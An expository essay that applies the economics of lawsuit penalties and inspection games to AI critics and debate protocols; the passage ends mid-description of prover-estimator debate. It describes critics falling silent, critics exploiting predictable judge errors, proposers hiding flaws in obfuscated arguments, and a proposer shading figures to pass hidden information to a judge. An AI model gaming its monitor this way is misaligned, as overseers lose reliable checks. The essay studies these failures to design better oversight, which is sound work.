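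Their example has two possible victims, who are equally likely to be injured. One would win at trial with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.8. A trial costs each side $20,000, the award is $100,000, and losers pay no penalty. Both victims would sue, since even the weaker case has an expected award of $30,000, which exceeds the cost of trial. Including trial costs, the defendant expects to lose $50,000 to the weaker plaintiff and $100,000 to the stronger one, or $75,000 on average.

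If the award rises to $174,000 and a losing plaintiff must pay $46,000, the weaker case is worth 0.3 × $174,000 − 0.7 × $46,000 = $20,000. That only just covers the cost of the trial, so one more dollar of penalty would keep that plaintiff out of court. The stronger case is worth 0.8 × $174,000 − 0.2 × $46,000 = $130,000. Adding the defendant's own costs and multiplying by the one-half chance that the stronger plaintiff is the victim gives $75,000 again. The defendant's expected cost is therefore the same as before, but there are half as many trials.

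A penalty alone would not achieve this. If the award stays at $100,000, a penalty of about $14,300 is enough to deter the weaker plaintiff, but the defendant's expected loss falls from $75,000 to about $48,600. The English rule raises the award and the penalty by $20,000 each, which is too little to deter the weaker plaintiff, whose case would still be worth $22,000, more than the cost of bringing it.

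Polinsky and Rubinfeld prove that the best penalty for losing plaintiffs is positive whenever plaintiffs' chances of winning vary and the award can rise with the penalty. Raising the award mostly helps plaintiffs who are likely to win, while raising the penalty mostly hurts those who are likely to lose. The result also holds when the parties can settle, but the higher stakes then discourage weaker plaintiffs from going to trial rather than from filing.

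This penalty can deter plaintiffs whose claims are true. In the model, everyone who considers suing has been harmed, but some have a better chance of winning because they have better evidence. For example, one buyer of a defective product may have kept the receipt while another threw it away. The penalty saves money by keeping the second buyer out of court, even though that buyer's claim is just as true. The AI critic in the prime-number example is in a similar position, because it knows that the proof is wrong but cannot demonstrate this to the judge.

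### Charging only those who lose badly

Bebchuk and Chang want people to sue if and only if they believe they deserve to win. If plaintiffs could predict rulings perfectly, the English rule would achieve this, because a deserving plaintiff would recover all costs and an undeserving one would be sure to lose. When rulings are uncertain, neither rule works in general. Suppose the court is equally likely to err in either direction, so that a plaintiff with a borderline case has a 50 percent chance of winning. The right rule then has a break-even probability of 50 percent. In the table above, both rules do this only when costs are 50 each. When costs are 20 each, people sue over claims they believe are bad, and when costs are 60 each, some people with good claims don't sue.

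Their remedy is to make the payment depend on the margin of victory, because a plaintiff who loses by a wide margin is less likely to have believed in the case than one who loses narrowly.

In a simple example, a case's merit is scored on a scale, and the plaintiff deserves to win if the score is above 50. The plaintiff knows the true score, but the court's estimate may be up to 20 points too high or too low, with every error in that range equally likely. The award is 100 and each side's costs are 40. Under Bebchuk and Chang's formula, the plaintiff should pay the defendant's costs only if the court's estimate is below 40. A plaintiff with a true score of 50 then wins 50 on average, spends 40, and has a one-in-four chance of paying another 40, so the expected gain from suing is zero.

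| True merit | American rule | English rule | Plaintiff pays both sides' costs if the reading is below 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 (should not sue) | +5 | +1 | −7 |
| 50 (borderline) | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| 52 (should sue) | +15 | +19 | +7 |

The numbers in the table are the plaintiff's average gains from suing. Only the margin-based rule deters the case with a merit of 48 while leaving the case with a merit of 52 worth bringing. At costs of 60 each, the American rule deters too many good cases, which can be remedied by making a defendant who loses badly pay the plaintiff's costs.

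Legal costs may also be too small to deter plaintiffs. If each side's costs were 20, a borderline plaintiff who always had to pay both sides' costs would spend 40 to win 50 on average, so the court would need a fine larger than the costs to deter the suit. Bebchuk and Chang also let society choose a standard other than "deserves to win". For example, courts may want to hear a novel legal argument that will probably fail, and they can set a more lenient threshold for it.

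The main difficulty with this scheme is that the court has to know how large its own errors tend to be. It also has to measure the margin, which gives the parties another issue to dispute. Bebchuk and Chang think courts could still use rough rules of thumb, since random mistakes about the margin would tend to cancel out, though consistent mistakes in one direction would not.

### Errors that the plaintiff can predict

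The effect of court error depends on whether the plaintiff can predict it. Rasmusen (1995), in *Predictable and Unpredictable Error in Tort Awards*, gives the example of a plaintiff who knows that he caused an accident himself but also knows that a credible witness believes otherwise. This plaintiff can sue with confidence, while one who knows only that judges are sometimes inattentive cannot tell whether the court will err in his favor.

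The English rule, under which the loser pays both sides' costs, encourages suits by plaintiffs who expect to fool the court. With an award of 100 and costs of 20 for each side, a plaintiff who is certain to fool the court gains 100 under the English rule, compared with 80 under the American rule, where each side pays its own costs.

In Rasmusen's model, whether predictable or unpredictable court errors produce more bad suits depends on litigation costs. True damages are 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the court's measurement is one too high 20 percent of the time and one too low 20 percent of the time. When litigation costs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, people who have suffered no damage sue 17.5 percent of the time if they can predict the error and 16 percent if they can't. When half of the potential plaintiffs instead have a low cost of 0.3, they sue about 20 percent of the time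 if they can predict the error and about 60 percent if they can't. Cheap litigation makes it worthwhile to gamble on an unpredictable error, whereas people who can predict the error sue only if it favors them.

Rasmusen also argues that a sensible court should discount the evidence if it knows that people tend to sue when the evidence happens to exaggerate their losses, particularly for kinds of harm that are usually not the defendant's fault. Honest plaintiffs then receive less, and some stop suing. If most potential claims for a kind of harm are bad and the court makes large errors, the best policy may be to hear none of them.

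When the error is unpredictable, however, the decision to sue is evidence about the true damage. A person who pays to bring a case that looks weak probably knows that the damage is greater than it appears, so the court should adjust the award upward.

Bone thinks that economists exaggerate the importance of court error in frivolous suits. A court that is often wrong in close cases may still rarely be wrong when the evidence overwhelmingly favors the defendant, because the defendant will find that evidence and present it clearly. This argument is reasonable for a courtroom with competent lawyers on both sides, but it applies less well to a debate in which the proposer gets no rebuttal or the judge cannot follow the rebuttal.

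### When baseless suits do some good

Shavell's *The Social versus the Private Incentive to Bring Suit* identifies two differences between private and public interests in a lawsuit. Plaintiffs ignore the costs that their suits impose on others, which tends to produce too many suits. They also ignore the effect of suits on how carefully other people behave, which can make the number of suits either too high or too low.

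Stone and Miceli (2013), in *The Impact of Frivolous Lawsuits on Deterrence*, use the second effect to argue that baseless suits are occasionally useful. They extend Katz's model with an earlier stage in which a supermarket owner decides how many stores to run and how much to spend on safety. Some customers then have genuine accidents, and others bring what Stone and Miceli call piggyback suits, over injuries the store did not cause.

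In their example, a genuine accident costs the victim $100,000, plus $500 to file a claim. A trial costs each side $15,000, so the victim will settle for $85,000. The owner can spend $10,000 a year on safety in each store, which leaves a 30 percent chance of an accident, or $25,000, which reduces the chance to 15 percent. The extra $15,000 would save the owner 0.15 × $85,000 = $12,750 in settlements, so the owner does not spend it. But it would save victims 0.15 × $100,500 = $15,075 in losses and filing costs, so spending it would be slightly better overall.

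If there are enough piggyback claims to make the owner refuse to settle, a genuine accident costs the owner $115,000, including the trial, and the extra safety spending saves $17,250. The owner makes the store safer because the false claims have made true claims more expensive.

The public gain from better safety in this example is only $75 per store, before subtracting the cost of any trials. Stone and Miceli find that the overall effect of piggyback suits can be good or bad, since they can also make a business too small. Stone and Miceli do not recommend encouraging such suits, partly because it is hard to tell when the suits would help.

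This is a weak argument for tolerating baseless objections in AI training. If proposers are too careless, a designer can increase the penalty for real flaws without having critics invent more. The unwanted side effect does apply to AI training, because a proposer that expects attacks on everything it does may attempt less.

### Which results apply to an AI critic

The models of Rosenberg and Shavell, Bebchuk, and Katz all depend on settlement. Rosenberg and Shavell later proposed letting defendants bar settlement, and Sichelman's *Why Barring Settlement Bars Legitimate Suits* argues against the idea. If no settlement is possible, a plaintiff who would never go to trial has nothing to gain from filing. In most AI debates the judge rules on every objection, so the critic can't gain anything by offering to drop one. Katz's result about filing costs therefore doesn't apply there. If a critic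 gains only from favorable rulings, a charge on every objection raises the probability of success it needs to break even.

A claim can have nuisance value even without a formal settlement. Rosenberg and Shavell note that their argument requires only that a claim will probably succeed unless the other side spends more to defeat it than the claimant spent to make it. A programmer who rewrites sound code because arguing with an automatic reviewer would take longer is in effect settling a nuisance suit. The same could happen in a debate where an unanswered objection wins by default and the proposer has room to answer only a few. If the judge checked unanswered objections, unfounded ones would lose most of this advantage.

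Another difference is that plaintiffs pay for their own lawyers, whereas a critic's reward normally includes no penalty for the computing time it uses. Rasmusen's 1998 essay on nuisance suits describes a company whose threat to go to trial is believable because it has already paid its in-house lawyers a flat salary. An AI critic is always in this position, and with no penalty for computing time, its break-even probability of winning under the American rule is zero.

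A designer can fill this gap by making the critic's reward account for the judge's time. Suppose that reviewing an objection takes judge time worth 20, that a correct objection is worth 100, and that the judge makes no mistakes. An objection is then worth reviewing if it has more than a 20 percent chance of being right. If the critic gains 100 for a correct objection and loses 20 for a failed one, it will object whenever that chance is above 20/120, or about 17 percent, which is slightly too often. The penalty has to be 25 to raise the threshold to 20 percent, because the penalties for failed objections must also account for the time spent reviewing correct ones. Deducting 20 for every objection, right or wrong, gives the same threshold.

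Wealth and attitudes to risk complicate the legal models but mostly don't matter for a critic. Polinsky and Rubinfeld's reasoning implies that awards and penalties should be as high as possible, though they expect fairness and the burden of bearing risk to limit this in practice. People also can't pay more than they own. Bebchuk and Chang add that a given rule deters people more if they dislike risk, so courts should be gentler with poorer plaintiffs and in unsettled areas of law. A critic has no savings to lose, and ordinary training rewards it for its average score, so neither wealth nor risk aversion is a direct reason to moderate its penalties. Large penalties can still make a model stop objecting altogether, though the cause is the training process rather than risk aversion.

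The results that apply best to AI debate, such as Polinsky and Rubinfeld's, require only that review takes resources and rulings are uncertain. In a constant-sum contest, a larger reward for upheld objections maintains pressure on the proposer, while a larger penalty removes the weakest objections. Training may cancel the effect of these higher stakes, however, because GRPO's rescaling removes any increase that multiplies all rewards by the same factor.

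Rasmusen's distinction probably matters more in AI training than in court. A plaintiff may face a particular judge once, but a critic may argue before the same judge model many thousands of times, so it can learn which invented flaws that judge accepts. Errors that looked random at the start of training then become predictable, and a penalty for losing deters those objections less and less. This is a reason to remeasure the judge's error rate during training, using the objections the critic has learned to make.

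Bebchuk and Chang's margin rule is also easy to adapt. If a judge model casts eight votes, as in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a designer could penalize the critic only when at least seven go against it. A critic that lost five to three would not be penalized. This comes closer to penalizing poor grounds than an ordinary outcome-based penalty does, and it requires no extra votes from the judge.

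But the rule assumes that a well-founded claim rarely loses by a wide margin. Eight votes from one model may all reflect the same mistake, and a judge that can't follow the primality test may reject it unanimously. A designer would need to try the rule on known flaws that this judge finds hard, and count how many correct objections lose by seven votes or more.

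## False-alarm penalties when the audited AI adapts

The break-even rule assumes that the critic estimates the chance of a flaw but does not influence it. In training, however, the proposer also learns, and how often it gives bad answers depends partly on how often the critic objects. A penalty that makes the critic more reluctant to object can therefore make flaws more common. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, by Agarwal, Lin, Braverman and Hazan of Princeton University, models this effect as a game between the two AIs and tests a remedy on programming tasks.

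### From crime to inspection

The game comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974, first published 1968) assumes that people commit an offense if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. For example, if someone would gain 10 from an offense and has a 20 percent chance of being convicted, the punishment must be greater than 50 to deter them. Becker asks how much society should spend on enforcement and how severely it should punish. He assumes that society sets the chance of conviction and that the police have no interests of their own.

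In an inspection game, the enforcer is also a player. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes a version in which a citizen decides whether to commit a crime and an inspector decides whether to inspect. Suppose the citizen gains 4 from a crime and loses 10 if caught, while the inspector loses 1 by inspecting and gains 4 from a catch. If nobody inspects, citizens gain from crime. Once crime is common, inspectors gain from inspecting, and once inspection is common, citizens no longer gain from crime. Inspectors then gain nothing by inspecting honest citizens, so they stop, and citizens can gain from crime again.

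The only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that both sides act at random and neither can gain by changing its strategy. The inspector breaks even when 25 percent of citizens commit crimes (0.25 × 4 = 1), and the citizen breaks even when the inspector inspects 40 percent of the time (0.4 × 10 = 4).

If the punishment rises from 10 to 40, the inspection rate falls to 10 percent and the crime rate stays at 25 percent. Each side's behavior depends on the other side's payoffs, so a harsher punishment for citizens changes only what inspectors do. The political scientist George Tsebelis published this result in 1990 as *Penalty Has No Impact on Crime*. But the inspector's costs, such as a false-alarm penalty, do affect crime. If an inspection costs 2 instead of 1, the crime rate doubles to 50 percent.

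### The proposer and the critic as players

Agarwal and colleagues call the proposer a solver and the critic an auditor. Auditing an answer means sending it to a judge, who never errs in the basic version, so auditing amounts to objecting. The proposer normally receives a reward A and loses D if an audit exposes a bad answer. It also gains Ω from any bad answer, where Ω represents whatever in ordinary training favors bad behavior, such as a preference for confident guesses over admissions of doubt. The critic receives a catch reward R for exposing a bad answer, loses an audit cost k on every audit, and loses a false-alarm penalty L if the answer was good.

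| | Critic audits | Critic stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Good answer | proposer A, critic −L − k | proposer A, critic 0 |
| Bad answer | proposer A − D + Ω, critic R − k | proposer A + Ω, critic 0 |

Let a be the share of good answers. An audit earns the critic (1 − a)R − aL − k on average, which is zero when

a = (R − k) / (R + L)

The proposer gains Ω from a bad answer but loses D if the critic audits it, so bad answers break even when the critic audits a share Ω/D of answers. If the critic gains 1 for each catch and loses 0.1 for each audit, the equilibrium share of good answers is 90 percent with no false-alarm penalty, 60 percent with a penalty of 0.5, and 30 percent with a penalty of 2.

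Suppose 90 percent of answers are good and the designer introduces the penalty of 0.5. An audit that used to break even now loses 0.45 on average, so the critic audits less. Bad answers then become profitable for the proposer, and their share rises from 10 to 40 percent. With that share, an audit earns an average of 0.4 from catches and loses 0.3 in penalties and 0.1 in costs, so auditing breaks even again.

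The penalty doesn't change the audit rate at equilibrium, which depends only on the proposer's payoffs. If Ω is 0.5 and D is 2, the critic audits 25 percent of answers either way. Out of 1,000 answers, false alarms fall from 225 to 150, but only because there are fewer good answers to accuse. Missed flaws rise from 75 to 300.

At equilibrium, the share of bad answers is (L + k)/(R + L). Without the audit cost k, this equals the break-even probability, L/(R + L), at which a single critic starts to object. When the proposer adapts, the share of bad answers rises until it reaches that threshold. A critic that doesn't pay for computing time has no audit cost, so the false-alarm penalty may be the only thing that makes auditing unprofitable.

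Raising R, the critic's reward for catching a bad answer, brings the good answers back, but raising D, the proposer's loss when it is caught, doesn't, because the critic responds by auditing less. To keep 90 percent of answers good, R has to rise to 5.5 when the false-alarm penalty is 0.5, and to 19 when it is 2. Awards and penalties also have to rise together in Polinsky and Rubinfeld's model of lawsuits, though the increases here are much steeper.

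### Critics that can tell good answers from bad

These large effects depend on the critic auditing good and bad answers equally often. A useful critic reads the answer first. Suppose reading lowers the critic's payoff by 0.1, and the critic then objects to 80 percent of bad answers and 5 percent of good ones. Reading breaks even when 0.8(1 − a)R = 0.05aL + 0.1. The false-alarm penalty now matters much less, because the critic seldom incurs it.

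An appendix to the paper allows for errors by the judge and the proposer. Suppose the judge upholds objections to bad answers with probability s = 0.8 and objections to good ones with probability f = 0.3, and that one answer in ten turns out bad when the proposer aimed for good, or the reverse. The critic again audits without reading, and is penalized whenever the judge rejects its objection. The last column below uses the appendix's formula.

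| False-alarm penalty (R = 1, k = 0.1) | Critic audits blindly | Critic reads first | Critic audits blindly, judge and proposer err |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% good | 88% good | 90% good |
| 0.5 | 60% good | 85% good | 80% good |
| 2 | 30% good | 78% good | 20% good |

Without a penalty, the critic in the last column audits every answer. Even if the proposer always aims for a good answer, the judge upholds 35 percent of the objections, and most of those rulings are mistakes. With Ω = 0.5 and D = 2 as before, the penalty of 0.5 reduces audits to about 63 percent of answers. The judge then wrongly rules against 15 percent of all answers instead of 27 percent, but the share of all answers that are bad and go uncaught rises from 2 percent to 10 percent. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of error is compared with the other.

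False alarms can also weaken deterrence, because a proposer has less reason to give good answers if the judge often condemns them anyway. When a critic objects to everything, the same judge condemns 80 percent of bad answers and 30 percent of good ones, a difference of 50 percentage points. When the critic reads first, the judge condemns 64 percent of bad answers and 1.5 percent of good ones. This critic misses more flaws, but the difference grows to 62.5 points. A penalty that makes a critic more selective can therefore strengthen deterrence, as long as the critic keeps reading.

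### Why training need not settle at the equilibrium

In the basic game, nothing pulls the two sides back to the mixed equilibrium once they leave it. With a penalty of 0.5, the equilibrium is 60 percent good answers. If the proposer improves to 80 percent, each audit loses the critic 0.3 on average, so the critic audits less. The proposer then gains from giving bad answers, but the critic keeps cutting back until the share of good answers drops below 60 percent. By the time the critic audits often enough to deter bad answers, they are common, so it keeps increasing its audits until the share of good answers rises above 60 percent, and the cycle repeats.

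Ishikawa and Fontanari show that crime and inspection cycle in this way indefinitely when large populations gradually imitate their more successful members. The average over a full cycle equals the equilibrium, so the formula still predicts that average. Under the same kind of learning, the 60 percent would be a long-run average, and a training run could stop well above or below it.

In small populations, chance eventually eliminates one of the behaviors, and imitation can't bring it back. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors who started evenly divided. Crime nearly always died out when the punishment was very large, and also when it was barely larger than the gain from crime. Crime was most likely to take over when the punishment was between these extremes. So the size of the punishment affected the final level of crime, contrary to the equilibrium result. The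 collapse into silence that Che and colleagues explain can trap an AI critic in a similar way.

Experiments with people partly support the inspection game's predictions. Agarwal and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which inspectors inspected less when punishments were higher, as the theory predicts, but offenders responded to the punishments more than it predicts. The theory may therefore be more reliable about the direction of an incentive's effect than about the resulting rates.

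Agarwal and colleagues want the system to stay near the point where all answers are good and the critic has no need to object. No fixed set of rewards in their basic game can keep it there, because a proposer that is never audited gains by giving bad answers. But models change gradually during training, so a designer who keeps adjusting the rewards may be able to keep both models close to that point.

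### Changing the rewards during training

The experiment used two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model for writing code. The proposer wrote a Python program or declined the task. The critic read the program and either stayed silent or wrote a one-line test that a correct program should pass and this one should fail. The system ran the program against both known tests and the critic's test, so the rewards did not depend on a judge's opinion.

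Training lasted 80 rounds, each with 75 steps for the proposer and then 75 for the critic. After each round, an automatic controller scored the pair on tasks kept out of training. A correct program that the critic left alone counted 1, a caught error 0.5, a declined task 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and a missed error −1. The controller then chose one of eight reward profiles for the next round, favoring those with good recent scores while still trying the others. Three of them give the critic these rewards:

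| Critic's result | Default | Audit-seeking | False-alarm-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches a bug | +1 | +1.7 | +0.75 |
| Raises a false alarm | −1 | −0.55 | −1.7 |
| Stays silent about a correct program | +0.05 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Stays silent about a buggy program | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Writes an invalid test | −2 | −1.2 | −1 |
| Break-even chance of a bug | 51% | 22% | 71% |

The last row assumes that the critic's test is valid and catches the bug if there is one. Four of the other five profiles changed only the proposer's rewards, and the fifth penalized missed bugs more heavily.

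Agarwal and colleagues compared this system with three alternatives. One kept the default profile throughout, another gave both models fixed rewards of 0 or 1, and the third trained the proposer alone for the same total number of steps. The main measure was the hallucination rate, the share of all attempts in which the proposer submitted an incorrect program.

In the first version of the paper, the rate on held-out tasks fell from 64 to 41 percent with changing rewards. It ended at 60 percent under the fixed default profile and 63 percent under the other two alternatives, so the rate with changing rewards was 32 percent lower than with the best alternative. The revised version reports reductions of 52 percent on held-out tasks and 32 percent on LiveCodeBench, a separate collection of programming-contest problems. The main comparison uses one training run per scheme, so some of the difference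 could be luck.

Much of the improvement came from the proposer declining tasks, and it chose which ones to decline fairly well. When Agarwal and colleagues forced it to answer every task, 86 percent of its programs were wrong on the held-out tasks it would have declined, compared with 58 percent on all held-out tasks. On LiveCodeBench, the proposer solved about as many problems as the original model.

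But the hallucination rate can be misleading by itself. A proposer trained alone with a reward of 0.1 for declining cut the rate to 1 percent by declining 97.5 percent of the tasks, and it solved only 1.5 percent.

### What happened to false alarms

Under the fixed default profile, the critic stayed silent about 99.7 percent of the time by round 46, so it raised almost no false alarms but also caught almost no bugs. Agarwal and colleagues explain this with their model, in which objecting stops being worthwhile as the proposer improves, and errors then go unreported.

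Their explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. At the end of this run, 60 percent of the proposer's attempts on held-out tasks were incorrect, which is above the default profile's break-even chance of 51 percent. Errors may have been rarer on the training tasks. But the critic also had to write a working test, and it lost 2 points for an invalid one and nothing for staying silent about a buggy program. A critic with one invalid test in ten would lose an average of 0.2 points per task, as much as it would gain by catching a bug in one program out of five.

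The 0-or-1 scheme, which had no false-alarm penalty, kept the critic active. But it also gave the critic no reward for silence and a full point for a test that a correct program passed. Because the two schemes differ in several ways, the collapse can't be attributed to the false-alarm penalty alone.

The controller's choices don't show which penalty is best either. It used each profile between 8 and 11 times, and its final estimates of their value ranged only from 0.26 to 0.28. The estimates for the audit-seeking and false-alarm-averse profiles were both about 0.27, although one penalty was three times the other. The benefit may have come from changing the rewards regularly rather than from finding good ones. A reader of Hazan's post *alignment as equilibrium design* suggested a useful way to test this by freezing the rewards once the system performs well and checking whether performance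 declines.

Another result suggests that the critic contributed less than the proposer. Agarwal and colleagues paired proposers and critics from different stages of the run with changing rewards. Later proposers generally did better whichever critic they were paired with, but critics stopped improving after about round 22. When proposers could revise their programs after reading the critic's feedback, the pair trained with changing rewards fixed 10 programs and broke 13 correct ones, while the pair trained with 0-or-1 rewards fixed 15 and broke 4.

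The experiment shows that a critic can stop objecting under rewards that look reasonable, while many answers are still wrong. It is weaker evidence about debate on open-ended questions, where no set of tests can settle who is right. The same reader pointed out that the approach assumes a reliable way to check answers.

### Keeping the critic from falling silent

For tasks without such tests, the revised paper proposes having a judge review every answer the critic objects to and a random sample of the others. If the judge finds a flaw that the critic missed, both the proposer and the critic can be penalized. The critic then can't avoid all penalties by staying silent, and the designer can estimate how many flaws the critic misses.

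In the basic game, where the critic audits without reading, a penalty for missed flaws works like a larger catch reward. Suppose the judge reviews 10 percent of the unchallenged answers, and the critic loses 10 points for each missed flaw a review exposes. The critic then loses 1 point on average by staying silent about a bad answer, so objecting leaves it 2 points better off than silence, instead of 1. With a false-alarm penalty of 0.5, the share of good answers at equilibrium rises from 60 to 76 percent. This works only if the judge is accurate. Reviewing fewer answers saves the judge time but makes the estimate of missed flaws noisier.

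A designer can also plant flaws in some of the answers the critic sees. Agarwal and colleagues cite a result by Rahman that occasional deliberate violations can keep a monitor honest when monitoring takes effort. In the basic game with a false-alarm penalty of 0.5, auditing breaks even for the critic when 40 percent of the answers it sees are bad. If a third of all the answers contain planted flaws, the critic reaches that threshold even when 90 percent of the proposer's own answers are good. The critic must not be able to recognize the planted flaws, or it will learn to object only to those.

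## What a failed challenge costs in formal debate protocols

In the models so far, a designer could set the penalty for a failed objection at any level. In a formal debate protocol, the penalty follows from the rules for who moves when, what the judge checks and how the result becomes a reward. Several protocols come with proofs that honest play wins, so they help show how large the penalty can be before it harms honest critics. The penalties differ greatly between protocols, mainly because some require the critic to locate the flaw and others don't.

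### Challenging a debater who changes an answer

The oldest of these rules comes from debates between people about physics puzzles, in which one expert defended the right answer and another defended a wrong one. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, report that dishonest debaters often avoided refutation by using a word in two senses. One debate was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills over. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but water spills only if the displacement of the ice and air together increases. Whichever half of the argument the honest debater attacked, the dishonest debater switched to the meaning of "displacement" that made that half true.

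The proposed remedy is cross-examination, in which a debater may question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has no information about what happened since. If it answers that "displacement" means the ice alone, the honest debater can attack the step from displacement to spilled water. If the opponent later gives a different answer, the honest debater can show the judge both answers.

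People can't easily be copied the way AI models can, so Barnes and Christiano suggest teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room before the debate begins. If a debater suspects that the opponent has changed an answer to suit the argument, the opponent's partner reads the debate only up to the disputed point and answers the same question. The challenger's partner then reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer came from the opponent's partner. If the guess is right, the challenger wins the debate.

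Barnes and Christiano had not tested this method, and they do not say what happens after a wrong guess. A commenter on the post considered a rule that a wrong guess loses the debate, but pointed out that it would not stop a side that expects to lose anyway. If the two answers are equally good, the guess has a 50 percent chance of being right, so a side with a 10 percent chance of persuading the judge can raise its chance of winning to 50 percent by making a baseless challenge.

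The penalty deters the side that is ahead. If a wrong guess carried no penalty and the debate continued, a side with a 90 percent chance of winning could raise it to 95 percent with a baseless challenge that succeeds half the time, so everyone would challenge. If a wrong guess loses the debate, the same challenge lowers that side's chance to 50 percent. But the penalty does little to deter a side that is far behind, because that side already has almost no chance of winning.

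Ordinary objections create the same problem. Barnes and Christiano note that a dishonest debater with a 10 percent chance of winning has a reason to make any objection with a more than 10 percent chance of success. In the break-even formula, the payoff for silence is the debater's current chance of winning, so the threshold for objecting falls as the debater's position gets worse. A designer cannot fix this by raising the penalty if the debater has nothing to lose beyond the debate.

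The reader concluded that a baseless challenge must have only a tiny chance of success. With AI debaters, repetition could achieve this. Suppose the challenger's copies must pick out the earlier copy's answer in at least 16 of 20 fresh pairs. Blind guessing succeeds about 0.6 percent of the time. If the opponent has changed its answer and each guess is right 90 percent of the time, the challenge succeeds about 96 percent of the time.

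Another suggestion in the same discussion was that the challenger ask a yes-or-no question and win if the opponent and the partner answer differently. This removes the guessing, but a challenger could ask something so obscure that two honest people would probably disagree.

### Stopping the debate at one step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) narrows the challenge to a single step of the proposer's work. In the simplest version, the proposer writes out every step of a long task, the critic names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because an honest debater needs to do little more work than the task requires, and the number of human judgments needed does not grow with the length of the task.

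The full version allows for disagreement among people. Suppose the proposer is reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn, and one step asks whether a certain study has a clear methodological flaw. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The proposer states the probability that a randomly chosen person would say yes, for example 75 percent.
2. The two debaters each supply a random number. The numbers together determine a yes or a no with the stated probability, and neither debater can rig the result alone.
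3. The critic either lets the debate continue or stops it.
4. If the critic stops the debate, the judge puts the question to a sample of people. The critic wins if the share who say yes differs from the proposer's figure by at least a fixed tolerance. Otherwise the proposer wins.

A failed stop therefore loses the whole debate, and the critic has only one.

Under the original rule, if the critic never stops the debate, the proposer wins when the task's final answer is yes and the critic wins when it is no. A critic that sees honest work heading toward "no" can therefore win by waiting. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes an unstopped debate as a win for the proposer, but that is not the original rule. It would mean that a proposer could carry out every step honestly, reach the answer "no", and still win.

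The tolerance depends on how sensitive the final answer is to small errors. A number K bounds this sensitivity. If every probability shifts by at most ε, the probability of a final "yes" shifts by less than Kε. The protocol sets d to 150K, rounded up, and the tolerance to 1/(4d). For K = 1, the tolerance is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. If the proposer said 75 percent, a stop fails when the sampled share is between about 74.83 and 75.17 percent.

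Such precision requires 192d² ln 100 human judgments, or about 20 million for K = 1. The number is the same whether the task has a thousand steps or a billion, which is the point of the theorem, but nobody could run the protocol with these constants.

The large sample makes the judge very accurate. The proof implies that when K = 1, the judge upholds a stop at least 98 percent of the time if the proposer's figure is off by at least 0.25 percentage points, and at most 2 percent of the time if it is off by less than about 0.08 points. In the notation used earlier, s is 0.98 and f is 0.02. With a reward of 1 for a successful stop and nothing for silence, any penalty between 1/49 and 49 would deter baseless stops without deterring well-founded ones.

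Even here, a losing critic will gamble, because it can still stop the debate after seeing the last answer. If that answer is yes, the critic is certain to lose unless it stops the debate, so a baseless stop is worth trying however small its chance of success. The proof allows for this by assuming that an honest proposer loses up to 2 percent of the debates it would otherwise have won. The gamble does little harm because it rarely works, whereas a blind guess in the teams-of-two game works half the time.

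The tolerance also determines which errors matter. A critic that correctly notices an error of 0.05 points and stops the debate will almost certainly lose. This is deliberate, because errors that small cannot change the final answer by much. Holland and colleagues point out that a proposer can exploit the tolerance by shading every figure slightly while staying within it. The pattern can convey information to the judge about an unrelated question, and the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose an additional check for figures that lean the same way over many rounds, which gives the judge more work.

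### When the critic knows there is a flaw but cannot find it

In doubly-efficient debate, the proposer has to write out all of the work, so an honest critic can find any faulty step by going through it. Many arguments are too long to write out in full. Recursive debate avoids this problem by letting the proposer divide a claim into a few sub-claims. The critic picks one to dispute, the proposer divides that one further, and they repeat this until the judge can check what is left.

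This works only if the critic knows which path to take. Suppose again that N is the product of two large primes and the proposer says it is prime. N has exactly one prime factor below its square root. The proposer divides the numbers up to the square root into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no prime factor of N. Nine of these claims are true. As before, the critic knows from a primality test that one is false but cannot tell which.

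If the critic can do no better than pick at random, it has a 1 in 10 chance of choosing the false claim. The proposer then divides the chosen range into ten smaller ranges, and the critic picks again. After three rounds, the critic has a 1 in 1,000 chance of still being on the right path. For a 617-digit number, reaching a single candidate would take about 300 rounds, so the critic would practically never win.

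The obfuscated arguments problem defeats recursive debate in this way even when the proposer doesn't know where the flaw is either. Cross-examination doesn't help in that case, because no copy of the proposer can reveal a location it doesn't know.

Barnes and Christiano encountered the problem in practice. Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates the pressure of a fluid to its speed, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong, because it implied that a perpetual motion machine would be possible without friction, but could not find the faulty step.

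An argument can contain many errors and still escape detection. Barnes and Christiano describe a dishonest debater who overstates a count and spreads the excess evenly over the interval being counted. Each time the honest debater picks one half at random, half of the errors drop out of the debate. If an argument starts with eight errors, the piece left after ten halvings contains an average of 8/1,024, or 1/128, of an error.

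Any rule that makes the critic lose when the sub-claim it chose turns out to be true is an outcome-based penalty for not knowing where the flaw is. In the three-round example, a critic that is certain the argument is flawed, and is right, loses 999 debates out of 1,000. Training would then reward the proposer for making arguments whose errors nobody can find.

### Betting on the critic's probabilities

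*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) has the critic assign a probability to each sub-claim instead of picking one to attack. The proposer then decides which of these probabilities to dispute. If the proposer has written one giant function full of untested logic, the critic can give the claims about that function low probabilities without finding a bug, and the proposer has to show that those probabilities are too low.

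The protocol calls the proposer the prover and the critic the estimator. At the start, the proposer answers the question and the critic states a probability that the answer is yes. Each round then has four steps:

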